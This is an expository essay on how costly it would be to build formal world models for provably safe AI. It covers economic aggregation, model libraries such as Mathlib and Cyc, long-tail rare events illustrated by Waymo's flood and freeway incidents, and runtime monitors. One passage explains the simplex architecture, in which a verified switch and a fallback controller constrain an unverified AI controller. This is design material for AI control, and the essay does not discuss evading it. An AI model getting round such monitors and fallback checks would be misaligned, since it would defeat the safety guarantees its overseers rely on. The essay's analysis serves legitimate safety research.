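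This can work well next to a machine. Suppose a worker may open the palletiser's guard door at any moment, for any reason. If the machine always stops before a hand can reach it, the proof needs the hand's speed and the machine's braking time, but not the worker's motives. The list of behaviours is complete because the door limits what the worker can do.

When people's actions affect each other, the proof has to cover every combination of their behaviours. For 12 workers with five possible behaviours each, that is 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations. A program could check that many, but not every combination for a city, so engineers would need to replace the individual combinations with a bound on what the whole group does.

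Such a bound is easy to find but often useless. Suppose 1,000 customers each order between zero and five pallets a week. A proof that the supply chain never runs out has to cover a week in which they order 5,000 pallets, even if they normally order 400. Similarly, if every depositor may withdraw everything on the same day, no one can prove that a bank that lends out deposits could pay them all from its own cash. Bank runs do happen, so the danger in this case is real, but the failed proof doesn't show how likely a run is or how much deposit insurance reduces that likelihood.

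The question about psychology is hardest to answer when the AI system communicates with people. If the specification is that a chatbot never manipulates anyone, no physical barrier, such as a guard door, separates the system from the harm, and a list of everything a person might believe after a conversation rules out almost nothing. Ammann agrees that the method isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify safety formally. She and her critics therefore disagree mainly about physical systems, and about how much of the danger from advanced AI involves them.

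### Aggregation in economics

A model of the economy needs layers that replace millions of people and firms with totals such as income, demand and output. Economists have long studied when such totals can replace data on individual people and firms, and several of their results limit what a sound summary can guarantee.

Total income, for example, does not determine total demand. Suppose one household spends 10 percent of its income on bottled drinks, another spends 30 percent, and together they earn 100 euros a day. They spend between 10 and 30 euros a day on drinks, depending on how much each earns. A model that keeps only their total income has to allow that whole range. Narrowing it requires recording how the income is divided.

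In the early 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved a much stronger result about excess demand, which is the difference between what people want to buy and what they want to sell at given prices. Even if every consumer is perfectly rational, total excess demand can have almost any shape, as long as there are at least as many consumers as goods and no price gets too close to zero. It must only change continuously with prices, depend on relative rather than absolute prices, and have a total value of zero, which means people plan to buy goods worth exactly as much as those they plan to sell.

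A modeller who knows only that individuals are rational can therefore conclude almost nothing about how a whole market responds to prices. Demand for a good may rise when its price rises, and many sets of prices may balance all markets. The theorem does not show that real markets behave this way. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that, under certain assumptions about how incomes are distributed, total demand falls when prices rise. But a summary that relies on this result is sound only if those assumptions hold, so someone has to check them against data and recheck them as incomes change.

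Lucas's warning, that people adapt to new rules, adds a further condition. If Fπ(x) is the set of states that can follow x when the AI system uses policy π, a sound summary requires

α(Fπ(x)) ⊆ G(α(x))

for every policy the system might use, whereas past data cover only the policies people have already tried. Suppose customers have always ordered 9,000 to 10,000 pallets a week, and a new pricing system offers a discount whenever orders fall below 9,200. Customers may learn to wait for the discount, and orders may fall to 6,000. Modelling how customers decide when to buy could restore the bound, but it would also bring back the detail that the total was meant to replace.

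Large firms cause a different problem, because their shocks don't average out. If firms vary independently and each firm's output has a standard deviation of σ percent, the total varies by

σ × √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²)

where s₁ to s_N are the firms' shares of output. With 10,000 equal firms and a σ of 10, the total varies by 0.1 percent. If one firm produces a fifth of the output and the others share the rest equally, it varies by 2 percent, or 20 times as much. Xavier Gabaix, in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2011), estimated that shocks to the 100 largest American firms explain about a third of the variation in the country's output growth.

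This problem takes the least work to fix, because a modeller can describe the 100 largest firms individually and summarise the rest statistically. This adds little work compared with modelling every firm, although the large firms are also the hubs whose failures spread furthest. The statistical summary still requires evidence that the smaller firms' shocks are independent.

Upper bounds based on physical capacity hold without any theory of behaviour. The economy's 10,000 bottling plants can't ship more than a million pallets a day, whatever their owners and customers want, so a proof that a million pallets a day never overload the roads would still hold after any change of policy. A proof that shops always have enough drinks in stock would need a lower bound on output, and the only one that physical capacity guarantees is zero, because the owners could decide to close every plant.

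## Reusable model libraries

Many of the economy's 10,000 plants contain the same kinds of machine. Engineers could describe a heater once, in a form general enough for most plants, and keep the description in a library. The total cost is then the price of the library plus the cost of fitting its components to each site:

cost = p × K(N) + f × N

K(N) is the number of distinct components that N plants need, p is the price of one component, and f is the cost of fitting components to one plant.

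Suppose K(N) is 20 × √N, so that one plant needs 20 components and 100 plants together need 200. A component takes two person-weeks instead of one, because it has to work in more than one plant. Fitting takes two person-weeks per plant, for tasks such as measuring how fast that plant's heater warms the water. The table gives the totals in person-weeks.

| Plants | From scratch | Library | Fitting | Library plus fitting |
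|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 24,000 |

The library doubles the cost of modeling a single plant, breaks even at about five plants, and cuts the cost of modeling the whole economy by 88 percent.

Beyond 400 plants, fitting takes more work than the library, and the work of fitting grows in proportion to the number of plants. Reuse therefore lowers the work per plant from 20 person-weeks to little more than 2, but total work still grows linearly in the long run. A team that extrapolated from its first 100 plants would overestimate the savings from reuse, because the scaling exponent g is 0.58 between 1 and 100 plants and 0.80 between 100 and 10,000. The totals also leave out interfaces, which at the earlier rate of 40 per plant and one day each would add 8 person-weeks per plant, four times the work of fitting.

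### How many components a library needs

The square root in K(N) is an assumption. Todd Veldhuizen's 2005 paper *Software Libraries and Their Reuse* presents a theory of reuse and counts from three large Unix installations. In these data, the number of distinct components grew roughly as the amount of code to the power 0.8. Veldhuizen called the data preliminary and had no theoretical explanation for the exponent. If plants followed the same rule, the costs in person-weeks would be as follows.

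| Plants | Components if K = 20 × N^0.5 | Total cost | Components if K = 20 × N^0.8 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 42 | 20 | 42 |
| 100 | 200 | 600 | 800 | 1,800 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 24,000 | 32,000 | 83,000 |

With the higher exponent, the library breaks even at about 54 plants instead of five. It still saves more than half the cost of modelling the economy, but the library itself now costs three times as much as fitting.

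The right exponent depends on how similar the plants are. Veldhuizen's programs came from all the kinds of work people do on research computers. Ten thousand bottling plants would have more in common than those programs do, so their exponent may be lower. The exponent for an economy that also contains hospitals, farms and banks may be closer to 0.8.

Most components in a large library are rarely used. Veldhuizen found that use roughly follows Zipf's law, which means the nth most popular component gets about 1/n as many uses as the most popular one. In a library of 2,000 components that follows this law exactly, the top 20 account for 44 percent of all uses, while the bottom 1,000, which take half the work to build, account for about 8 percent. Engineers can leave out the least-used components, since one that takes two person-weeks to build and saves less than one per use saves no time overall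 until at least its third use.

Veldhuizen also derived an upper limit on reuse. He describes the diversity of a field by a number H between 0 and 1. It is near 0 if people keep writing almost the same program, and 1 if every possible program is equally likely. A library compresses programs, because a short name stands in for a long component. Information theory shows that no method can compress the programs in a field to less than a share H of their original length on average, so

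share that can come from a library ≤ 1 − H

In the running example, fitting a plant's model takes 2 person-weeks, compared with 20 to build it from scratch. If effort is proportional to length, this corresponds to 90 percent reuse, which is possible only if H is at most 0.1. If H were 0.3, each plant would need at least 6 person-weeks of new work, or 60,000 person-weeks for the economy, however good the library was. However, Veldhuizen warns against equating length with effort and gives no measured value of H for any field.

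He also proved that, under certain assumptions, no finite library reaches this limit as programs grow longer, because there is always another useful component to add. An economy is finite, so a library for it could come close to the limit, but each additional component would tend to save less.

### What proof libraries cost to maintain

Libraries of formal mathematics resemble a library of world models more closely than ordinary software does, because they contain proofs as well as definitions. One of the largest is Mathlib, which volunteers started in 2017. It is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

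Mathlib's contributors reuse each other's work heavily. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counts 308,129 definitions, theorems and other entries with 8.4 million references between them, or about 27 per entry. The most referenced entries are basic. The fact that everything equals itself has 69,580 references, while the Chinese remainder theorem, a famous result about division, is not in the top 100. The most used components in a library of plant models might likewise be rules for mixing liquids or converting units, which would save little work per use.

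Mathlib's growth gives a rough test of K(N). *2021*, the Lean community's year-end review, reports that the library's definitions grew by 61 percent that year and its theorems by 65 percent. If definitions count as components and theorems as the things people build with them, the exponent is about 0.95, even higher than Veldhuizen's. But Mathlib's contributors keep adding new areas of mathematics, which is more like extending a model to new industries than adding another bottling plant.

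The number of people who have contributed to Mathlib has grown much faster than its yearly output. Mathlib gained about 290,000 lines in 2021. By October 2025 it had 2 million (van Doorn, *2 million*, 2025). If the two counts are comparable, it gained about 330,000 lines a year in between. Meanwhile, the total number of contributors rose from 209 to the 770 reported in Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib*. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) attributes the steady pace to strict human review.

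The evidence fits this explanation but does not prove it. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1,500 open proposals for changes and about 30 maintainers, who make the final decision on what to accept. Lean checks the proofs, so reviewers mainly judge whether other people can build on the new material, which takes expert knowledge. A library of world models would need this kind of review as well as the audit of its assumptions about reality.

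Libraries also take work to maintain. When Lean 4 replaced Lean 3, a program translated what it could, but the community still needed ten months to move about a million lines of Mathlib. They left more than 5,000 notes marking problems and workarounds, and about 1,500 of those notes remained in 2025.

Smaller upgrades also break proofs. Ilin's Lean Pool is a separate archive of 211 projects that AI agents maintain. Each of six Lean upgrades stopped between 2 and 75 percent of the archive's projects from compiling, including 97 of 191 in the latest upgrade. These figures need independent confirmation because Ilin states that AI produced almost everything in the paper outside one page.

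The Archive of Formal Proofs, the public collection of Isabelle proofs, grew from 2.25 million lines in 2019 to 4.8 million by 2025. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) reports that Isabelle's developers keep every entry working with the current version, so contributors don't have to do all the upkeep themselves. MacKenzie, Fleuriot and Vaughan surveyed the Archive's users for *An Evaluation of the Archive of Formal Proofs* (2021), and the 30 replies suggested that search and navigation were weaknesses. Ringer and colleagues note that users who find a suitable result may still have to restate their own problem before the result applies.

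### Libraries of physical components

Engineers already have libraries of models for machines. Modelica is a language for describing physical systems with equations. Version 4.0 of its standard library, from 2020, contains about 1,400 component models and 1,200 functions for electrical circuits, heat, fluids, mechanics and other areas. A pump model and a pipe model by different authors fit together because both use the same variables, such as pressure and flow, to describe the connection.

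The Modelica Standard Library has close to the 2,000 components that the square-root rule gives for the whole economy. But a typical component lets engineers simulate what a machine will do under chosen conditions, while a safety proof needs a bound that holds under all permitted conditions, so someone would have to add a contract to each component and prove it. The library also has no models of customers or markets. K(N) and f depend on how much of a real plant model engineers can take from the library, and its size alone doesn't show that.

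### The price of generality

Verifying a general component takes more work than verifying a specific one. Pelevina's bachelor's thesis, *Realization and Extension of Abstract Operation Contracts for Program Logic* (2014), measured the difference on small Java programs. A proof about a program normally relies on the exact contracts of the functions it calls, and breaks if one of those contracts changes. Pelevina replaced the contracts with placeholders and ran KeY, a program that searches for proofs, as far as it could go. She saved this partial proof and filled in the real contracts afterwards. When the program changed, KeY could reload the saved part and redo only the rest.

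She tested this on five versions of a bank transfer program and three versions of a student record program. With fully abstract contracts, the proof for one version took 62 percent more steps on average than an ordinary proof. With partly abstract contracts, which state exactly which variables a function may change, it took 39 percent more. But each program needed the saved part of the proof only once, so the total number of steps for all versions was lower.

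| Program | Versions | Ordinary contracts (steps) | Partly abstract | Fully abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | 5 | 6,421 | 3,854 | 6,281 |
| Student record | 3 | 3,242 | 2,826 | 2,978 |
| Transfer, with a log entry at the start | 3 | 47,746 | not tested | 49,240 |
| Transfer, with a log entry at the end | 3 | 7,499 | not tested | 9,780 |

The last two programs also record each transfer in a log, and for them the fully abstract contracts never saved enough work to make up for the work they added. Pelevina found that reuse saves the most work when a program is complicated but its specification is simple. A heater with many parts and a single temperature limit fits that description better than a market does.

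The running example assumes that a library component takes twice as long as an ordinary module, a larger increase for generality than Pelevina measured. However, she counted steps in mostly automatic proofs, which leaves out the human work of deciding what to make general.

Describing features separately can reduce the number of components a library needs. Suppose heaters come with three kinds of fuel, four sizes and five controllers. A library with one component for each combination needs 60 components, but one that describes fuels, sizes and controllers separately needs only 12. This works only if the choice of fuel doesn't affect how the controller behaves. Mathlib's contributors made a similar change to structures that combined algebraic properties with an ordering, and Baanen and colleagues report that it made the whole library compile 6 percent faster.

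### Cyc

The largest attempt to write down general knowledge by hand is Cyc. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to give computers common sense, such as the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. In 1986, he estimated that the project would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. According to a 2025 history by Yuxi Liu, Cyc eventually reached about 30 million statements, after roughly 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million.

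Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. It never reached that point, although his company sold applications of it for decades.

Cyc's 2,000 person-years are 100,000 person-weeks, which is 25 times the labor the economy's library would take under the square-root rule and only about 1.6 times with the exponent of 0.8. The comparison is loose, because Cyc was meant to cover everything an ordinary person knows, whereas a world model needs only what its specification depends on. But the components of a world model would need measurements or proven error bounds, which most of Cyc's statements didn't.

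### A shared language for models

ARIA's programme is trying to avoid a fixed list of concepts like Cyc's. Ammann argues that even a fixed modelling language would limit what people could model. Engineers describe some systems with differential equations, for example, and others with Petri nets, diagrams of how items move between stages of a process. She wants a "meta-ontology", a common language in which people can define these modelling languages and combine models written in them.

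The proposed foundation is category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things fit together. Ammann points out that circuits, Petri nets and many other models are all what category theory calls diagrams, which are collections of objects related by specific rules. She compares the goal to the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd published in 1970. Databases built on it let each firm define its own tables without first agreeing with other firms on what a table should contain.

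CatColab, an online tool from the Topos Institute that Ammann lists as further reading, is an early example of this approach. Users choose a modelling language, such as causal loop diagrams, which show whether an increase in one quantity raises or lowers another. They then build a model that follows the language's rules. The tool handles many languages in the same way because its developers define each one in a common mathematical framework.

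A common language could greatly reduce the work of translation. Translating directly between 20 modelling languages takes 190 translators, one for each pair. With a common language, 20 are enough, and each new language adds only one. But this doesn't reduce K(N), because someone still has to write the heater component and find a temperature bound that holds.

### Models built on different assumptions

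The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argues for AI systems with provable safety, thinks much of the content already exists. He points out that each engineering discipline has formal models of its domain and rules for designing safe systems, backed by experiments and physics. Some researchers, including a group in chemical physics, are already putting such models into Lean. If he is right, writing a library component would often mean translating a known model instead of developing a new one, which would lower p.

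One critic replied that the simplifications behind these models are specific to each application. Engineers simplify differently for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and have no general method for connecting the results. They often compensate with large safety margins, so that effects they can't model don't matter. A library could contain all of these models, but its users would still have to work out which ones they can combine.

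For example, a model of steady flow through a pipe usually assumes that the density of water is constant. A model of water hammer, the shock wave that follows when a valve closes suddenly, assumes that density changes with pressure. Each is useful in its own setting, but if the bottling plant's model includes both assumptions as facts, it contradicts itself. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every claim, including that the bottles never deform, and a proof checker would accept the proof because every step follows from the assumptions.

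Cyc's developers dealt with contradictions by dividing its knowledge into contexts called microtheories, each of which only had to be internally consistent. This lets contradictory models share a library, but a claim about the whole plant may depend on both the steady flow and the shock wave. The engineers could instead replace the constant density with a bound that is true in both cases, for example that at a given temperature the density varies by at most 0.1 percent for pressures up to 10 atmospheres. They would then have to redo every proof that relied on an exactly constant density.

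The work of reconciling components depends on how many pairs occur together, since only those need to agree. A library of 2,000 components has about 2 million pairs, but if each component occurs with ten others, only 10,000 pairs need reconciling. At one person-day per pair, that takes 2,000 person-weeks, or half the effort of building the library.

Models of human behaviour would probably take longer. One market component may assume that prices adjust immediately, and another that firms change their prices once a year. A bound that covers both has to allow for prices that are up to a year out of date, so it may be too loose to prove that shops never run out of drinks.

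## Rare cases and the long tail

Even a large library covers only the situations its authors thought of. A few ordinary causes, such as a jammed bottle or an empty cap hopper, account for most stoppages in a bottling plant. But a forklift can also hit the filler, wasps can build a nest over a sensor, or a supplier can send caps of the wrong size. Each of these may happen once in ten years, but there are many such rare events, and together they may cause a good share of the stoppages. A long tail is a set of many kinds of situation that are each rare but matter in total.

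### How many kinds a model has to cover

Suppose the k-th most common kind of situation has a frequency proportional to k^−α, so that a larger α means a thinner tail. A model that covers only the K most common kinds then leaves out a share of all occurrences of about

K^(1 − α) / ((α − 1) × ζ(α))

Here ζ(α) is the sum 1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α + …, which is about 1.64 when α is 2 and 2.61 when α is 1.5. The table shows how many kinds the model needs.

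| Share of occurrences covered | α = 3 | α = 2 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 6 | 61 | 5,900 |
| 99.9 percent | 20 | 610 | 590,000 |
| 99.99 percent | 64 | 6,100 | 59 million |

Making the uncovered share ten times smaller requires covering ten times as many kinds if α is 2, and 100 times as many if α is 1.5. The formula doesn't work when α is 1, as in Zipf's law, because the answer then depends on how many kinds exist. If there are a million kinds, covering 99 percent of occurrences requires about 866,000 of them.

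Breadth makes this worse if the permitted number of surprises stays fixed. Suppose each plant has 1,000 unusual situations a year, and all 10,000 plants in the economy draw on the same list of kinds. Covering 99 percent of situations leaves 10 surprises a year in one plant, but 100,000 in the economy. To leave only 10 in the whole economy, the uncovered share has to fall to one in a million. That requires covering about 610,000 kinds if α is 2, and 590 billion if α is 1.5. The number of kinds grows as N^(1/(α − 1)), so the scaling exponent g is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

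Rarer kinds can also do more harm per occurrence. If the harm from one occurrence of the k-th kind grows as √k, the total harm from that kind is proportional to k^−(α − 0.5). A list with an α of 2 then needs as many kinds as the table gives for an α of 1.5.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Engineers can estimate the uncovered share without knowing α. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. If n observations include f₁ kinds that occurred exactly once, then

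probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

To see why, imagine removing one observation at random and adding it back as the latest one. It would be new only if no other observation were of the same kind, which is true of f₁ of the n observations. For example, if 20 of a plant's last 1,000 stoppages were the only ones of their kind, about 2 percent of future stoppages will be of kinds that nobody there has seen.

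That percentage falls slowly as observations accumulate. After n observations, engineers have typically seen the kinds whose frequency is above about 1/n, which are roughly the n^(1/α) most common. The unseen share therefore shrinks as n^−(1 − 1/α). Making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many observations if α is 2, and 1,000 times as many if α is 1.5. Even if α is 2, a plant with 1,000 stoppages a year would need about a century of records to cut the unseen share from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. A hundred similar plants could collect that many records in a year.

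The estimate depends on what the engineers count as one kind of stoppage. If they classify every jammed bottle by brand, hour and operator, almost every stoppage looks new. The estimate also assumes that future situations are drawn independently from the same source as past ones. A new filler or cap supplier breaks this assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that such shifts will happen, because using powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

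The assumption fails completely when there is an adversary. A thief who studies the plant's alarm system looks for the one situation the alarm doesn't cover, and may find it even if only 0.2 percent of ordinary situations are of that kind.

### Test miles

Self-driving cars provide the best public record of how a system handles a long tail of rare cases. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it did no worse. A fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

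Fleets have since grown enough to drive such distances. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had more than 4,000 vehicles by September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). A fleet that size, driving nonstop, would cover 275 million miles in less than four months. Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities* reported that Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the summer of 2026.

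However, these miles come from many versions of the software, and only from the roads and weather in which Waymo chose to operate. They are strong evidence about driving on an ordinary evening in Phoenix, but not in a Denver snowstorm.

### Whether later cities were cheaper

Waymo's expansion into new cities is more about breadth. In a new city, people first drive the cars by hand to learn local conditions, as they did in Sacramento according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Entering Boston & Sacramento* (2026). The company then compares the system's driving with an established baseline and refines the software where the city differs. In Denver, Waymo spent several months mapping roads, training the system, building local teams and talking to residents, then gave employees driverless rides. Waymo also repeats its safety analysis for each new area, using twelve acceptance criteria (CleanTechnica's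 *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025)).

Waymo's expansion has sped up greatly. Google started the project in 2009, and Waymo opened its first public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020. It served five cities by November 2025 (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025) and 15 metropolitan areas a year later (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

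The time between admitting the first invited riders and opening to everyone also fell, as the table shows. The dates come from Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) posts for August 4 and for October 14.

| City | First invited riders | Open to everyone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | February 2026 | August 4, 2026 | 5 months |
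| San Antonio | February 2026 | October 14, 2026 | 8 months |
| San Diego and Tampa | September 2, 2026 | October 14, 2026 | 6 weeks |

This comparison leaves out the earlier work. Waymo announced test visits to San Diego in January 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Road Trip Visiting 10+ Cities in 2025*, 2025), 19 months before the first public riders. It announced visits to Las Vegas the same day, but that city was not among the September openings.

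Waymo claims in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) that the local peculiarities it has to deal with are "becoming fewer with every city". The dates show that later cities opened faster, which fits the claim, but Waymo could also have sped up by hiring more people and buying more cars. The dates suggest that later cities were also cheaper, but confirming that would require the hours or costs for each city.

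Even a large fall in cost would be evidence about learned driving systems more than about formal models. Waymo (2022) explained that the company designed its software to generalise from place to place so that engineers could concentrate on new climates and local rules. A neural network trained on thousands of roadworks may handle a new arrangement of cones without anyone describing it, whereas in a formal model someone has to write a rule that covers the arrangement and prove that the car is safe under it. The cost of checking the system against local conditions is better evidence about formal models, since both approaches need those checks in every city.

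### What new conditions did

Waymo's cars had trouble with floods soon after the company expanded in the South. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the current swept it into a creek. Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, restricted driving in areas prone to flash floods, and in May suspended service in six cities, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Another car drove into water in Atlanta after Waymo had issued a software update meant to prevent this (Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026)). In November, at least five cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco, where Waymo had operated for years.

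Waymo's cars met different rare cases on freeways than on city streets, as its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana had expected when freeway service began in November 2025 (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The company stopped freeway rides in May 2026 because cars had driven into construction zones, and resumed them in July after a recall. On November 5, three cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere else (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

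These events suggest two corrections to the coverage formula. First, it treats each kind as a single item that engineers can finish, but floods and construction zones caused problems again after Waymo had worked on them, because each includes many variants. Second, it uses one list of kinds, which mostly still works when adding another city, but adding freeways starts a new list.

This doesn't mean the cars are unusually dangerous. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. A system can get safer on average while rare situations still interrupt its service, because the average depends mostly on common situations. These reports don't count how often each kind of situation occurs, so they can't be used to estimate α for driving.

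### A rule for everything else

Defenders of formal models reply that a model doesn't have to list every case. It can cover all unlisted cases with one nondeterministic rule that allows machines and people to do anything physically possible. Suppose the bottles deform at 60 degrees, a thermal fuse cuts the heater's power at 54, and heat left in the heating element can warm the water by at most 5 degrees more. The water then stays below 60 whatever the software or the operator does. This still assumes that the fuse works and that nobody pours boiling water into the tank.

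The same approach fails for a moving car, because if the model allows anything to happen, a person may step out a metre in front of it, and no controller can prevent a collision. Engineers therefore also restrict the conditions in which the system may operate, which they call its operational design domain. In Dalrymple and colleagues' driving example, the car has to meet its full specification only in listed scenarios. Outside them, a backup system maintains a smaller core specification, using a model that assumes less about the surroundings.

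Waymo similarly restricts its operating domain, but without a formal proof. Even before the ban, it offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas. It was still testing its cars in snow in November 2026, two months after opening in Denver, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

A runtime monitor has to detect when the system leaves its domain, which can be hard. Robotics researcher Glen Chou points out in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026) that Waymo's cars typically can't precisely measure a puddle's depth. Forecasts can partly replace the missing measurement, but they cover whole regions instead of single streets. On November 23, Waymo stopped all service in the San Francisco Bay Area before expected storms and high tides arrived.

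A system with a proven guarantee still needs a monitor, because the guarantee rests on assumptions that can stop holding. Some critics object that a real guarantee would make the monitor unnecessary, but the system's safety depends on the monitor as much as on the proof.

### The simplex architecture

The simplex architecture combines a monitor with a fallback so that engineers don't have to verify the AI system itself. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s. It has three parts:

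1. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody understands, proposes an action.
2. A simple baseline controller comes with a proof that it can keep the system safe from any state in a set R, the recoverable states.
3. A switch works out every state that might follow the proposed action. If all of them are in R, it lets the action through. Otherwise, the baseline controller acts.

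Let F(x, u) be the set of states that may follow state x after action u, let b(x) be the baseline controller's action, and let S be the set of safe states. The proof needs two facts:

R ⊆ S

F(x, b(x)) ⊆ R for every x in R

The switch allows an action u only if F(x, u) ⊆ R. A system that starts in R is therefore still in R after one step and, by induction, after any number of steps. This holds whichever controller acts and however the advanced controller works.

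For the rinse tank, the baseline controller turns the heater off. A state is recoverable if the heat left in the element can't bring the water to 60 degrees. Suppose the water warms by at most 2 degrees a minute while the heater is on, and the leftover heat can add up to 5 more. If the switch checks the temperature once a minute, it can allow heating only when the water is below 53 degrees.

This reduces the modelling work considerably. The model has to be right about the next minute and a tank with its heater off, but it can leave out the AI system's plans and the day's orders. F still has to be sound. If a stuck valve lets hot water in and warms the tank by 10 degrees in a minute, the proof no longer applies. The tail of situations that can defeat the baseline controller is usually much shorter than the tail of all unusual situations, but it isn't empty.

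### Paying in lost availability

Each of these methods saves work on the model by giving up time or capacity that the system could otherwise use. The switch for the rinse tank rules out every temperature between 53 and 60 degrees. If killing bacteria required water at 55, the plant would need a more precise model or a different heater.

Suppose a plant has 1,000 unusual situations a year and stops for four hours whenever one isn't in its model. Covering 99 percent of them leaves 40 hours of stoppages a year, and covering 99.9 percent leaves 4, a saving of 36 hours. If each rule takes one person-day, the improvement takes about 2.2 person-years when α is 2 and about 2,300 when α is 1.5, which no owner would consider worthwhile.

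A safe fallback also makes the work grow more slowly with breadth. When N plants share a list, a rule is worth adding if it prevents enough stoppages across all of them to justify the work of writing it. The number of such rules grows as N^(1/α), and so do the total hours lost. The exponent g for the list is therefore 0.5 if α is 2 and 0.67 if α is 1.5, compared with 1 and 2 when the whole economy was limited to a fixed number of surprises. This slower growth is one of the strongest reasons to expect that a wide model could be practical to build, but it applies only where stopping is safe and the plants don't all stop at once.

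Stopping isn't always safe for a driverless car. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections where the traffic lights were out, and other drivers had to go around them (KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). In April 2026, at least a hundred driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in one city (Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026). In the November flood, operators needed half an hour to move one stranded car remotely to the right-hand lane (Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados*, 2026). The risk is greater when a whole fleet stops at once for the same reason, because the cars can block an ambulance.

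A bottling plant can usually stop without hurting anyone, as long as its customers have some stock, but switching off a power grid causes the blackout that the safety specification is supposed to prevent. Grid operators can disconnect some districts to keep the rest running. To choose which ones and how quickly, they need a model of how the whole grid will respond, so the fallback's model is almost as broad as the original.

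Stopping a payment system prevents wrong transfers, but it also prevents people from buying food or receiving wages. Shops could accept small card payments offline and settle them later. This would work for a few hours but become riskier as unpaid debts and fraud accumulated. A safety proof for that fallback would need limits on how long the outage lasts and how people behave during it, but such outages are themselves rare and there are few records of them.

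## Existing models of factories, power grids, climate and economies

Companies, grid operators, climate scientists and central banks already run models of very broad systems. They built these models to plan and forecast rather than to prove anything, but they still had to write them, gather data for them and maintain them. The table compares four models, each of a different breadth. The figures are rounded, and the builders count costs in different ways.

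| | Factory | Power grid | Climate | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BMW's virtual factories | Planning model of the western North American grid | Destination Earth (EU) | Agent-based model of Austria |
| What it represents | Buildings, machines, vehicles, manual work | High-voltage lines, generators, demand | Atmosphere, ocean, sea ice, land | Households, firms, banking, government |
| Components | More than 30 sites | About 20,000 connection points | About 20 million cells per layer of air | Individual households and firms in over 60 industries |
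| Team or budget | The carmaker's own planners; no cost given | Utilities across the region, which supply the data | Over €150 million for the first phase, plus supercomputers | Four authors, plus official statistics |
| Computing | Three days to check a new car for collisions | Minutes to simulate half a minute | Some of Europe's largest supercomputers | Many repeated runs per forecast |
| Accuracy | No error figure given | Failed to reproduce the 1996 blackout | Climate models disagree by a factor of three on warming | Similar to standard forecasting models |
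| Upkeep | Changes whenever a line or a car changes | New data about once a year | New observations every day for weather forecasts | New national accounts every quarter |
| Left out | How often machines fail | Most street-level wiring | People's decisions, which enter as scenarios | Machines and physical processes |

BMW announced in 2025 that it had digital twins (detailed virtual copies) of more than 30 production sites. One use is to check whether a new car will hit anything on its way through an assembly line. Staff used to check this by moving a car through the real line by hand, which took almost four weeks. BMW expects the twins to cut its planning costs by up to 30 percent. Collisions are easy to model because they depend on shapes that a scanner can measure, but a scan can't be used to predict how often a robot's brakes will fail.

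On August 10, 1996, swings in the power flowing across the western North American grid grew until the grid broke into four separate islands, and about 7.5 million customers lost electricity. When engineers reran the event in the standard planning model, the swings died out. They could reproduce the blackout only after they changed how the model described generator controls, a long direct-current line and customers' demand. The original model was unsound because it ruled out something that the real grid did.

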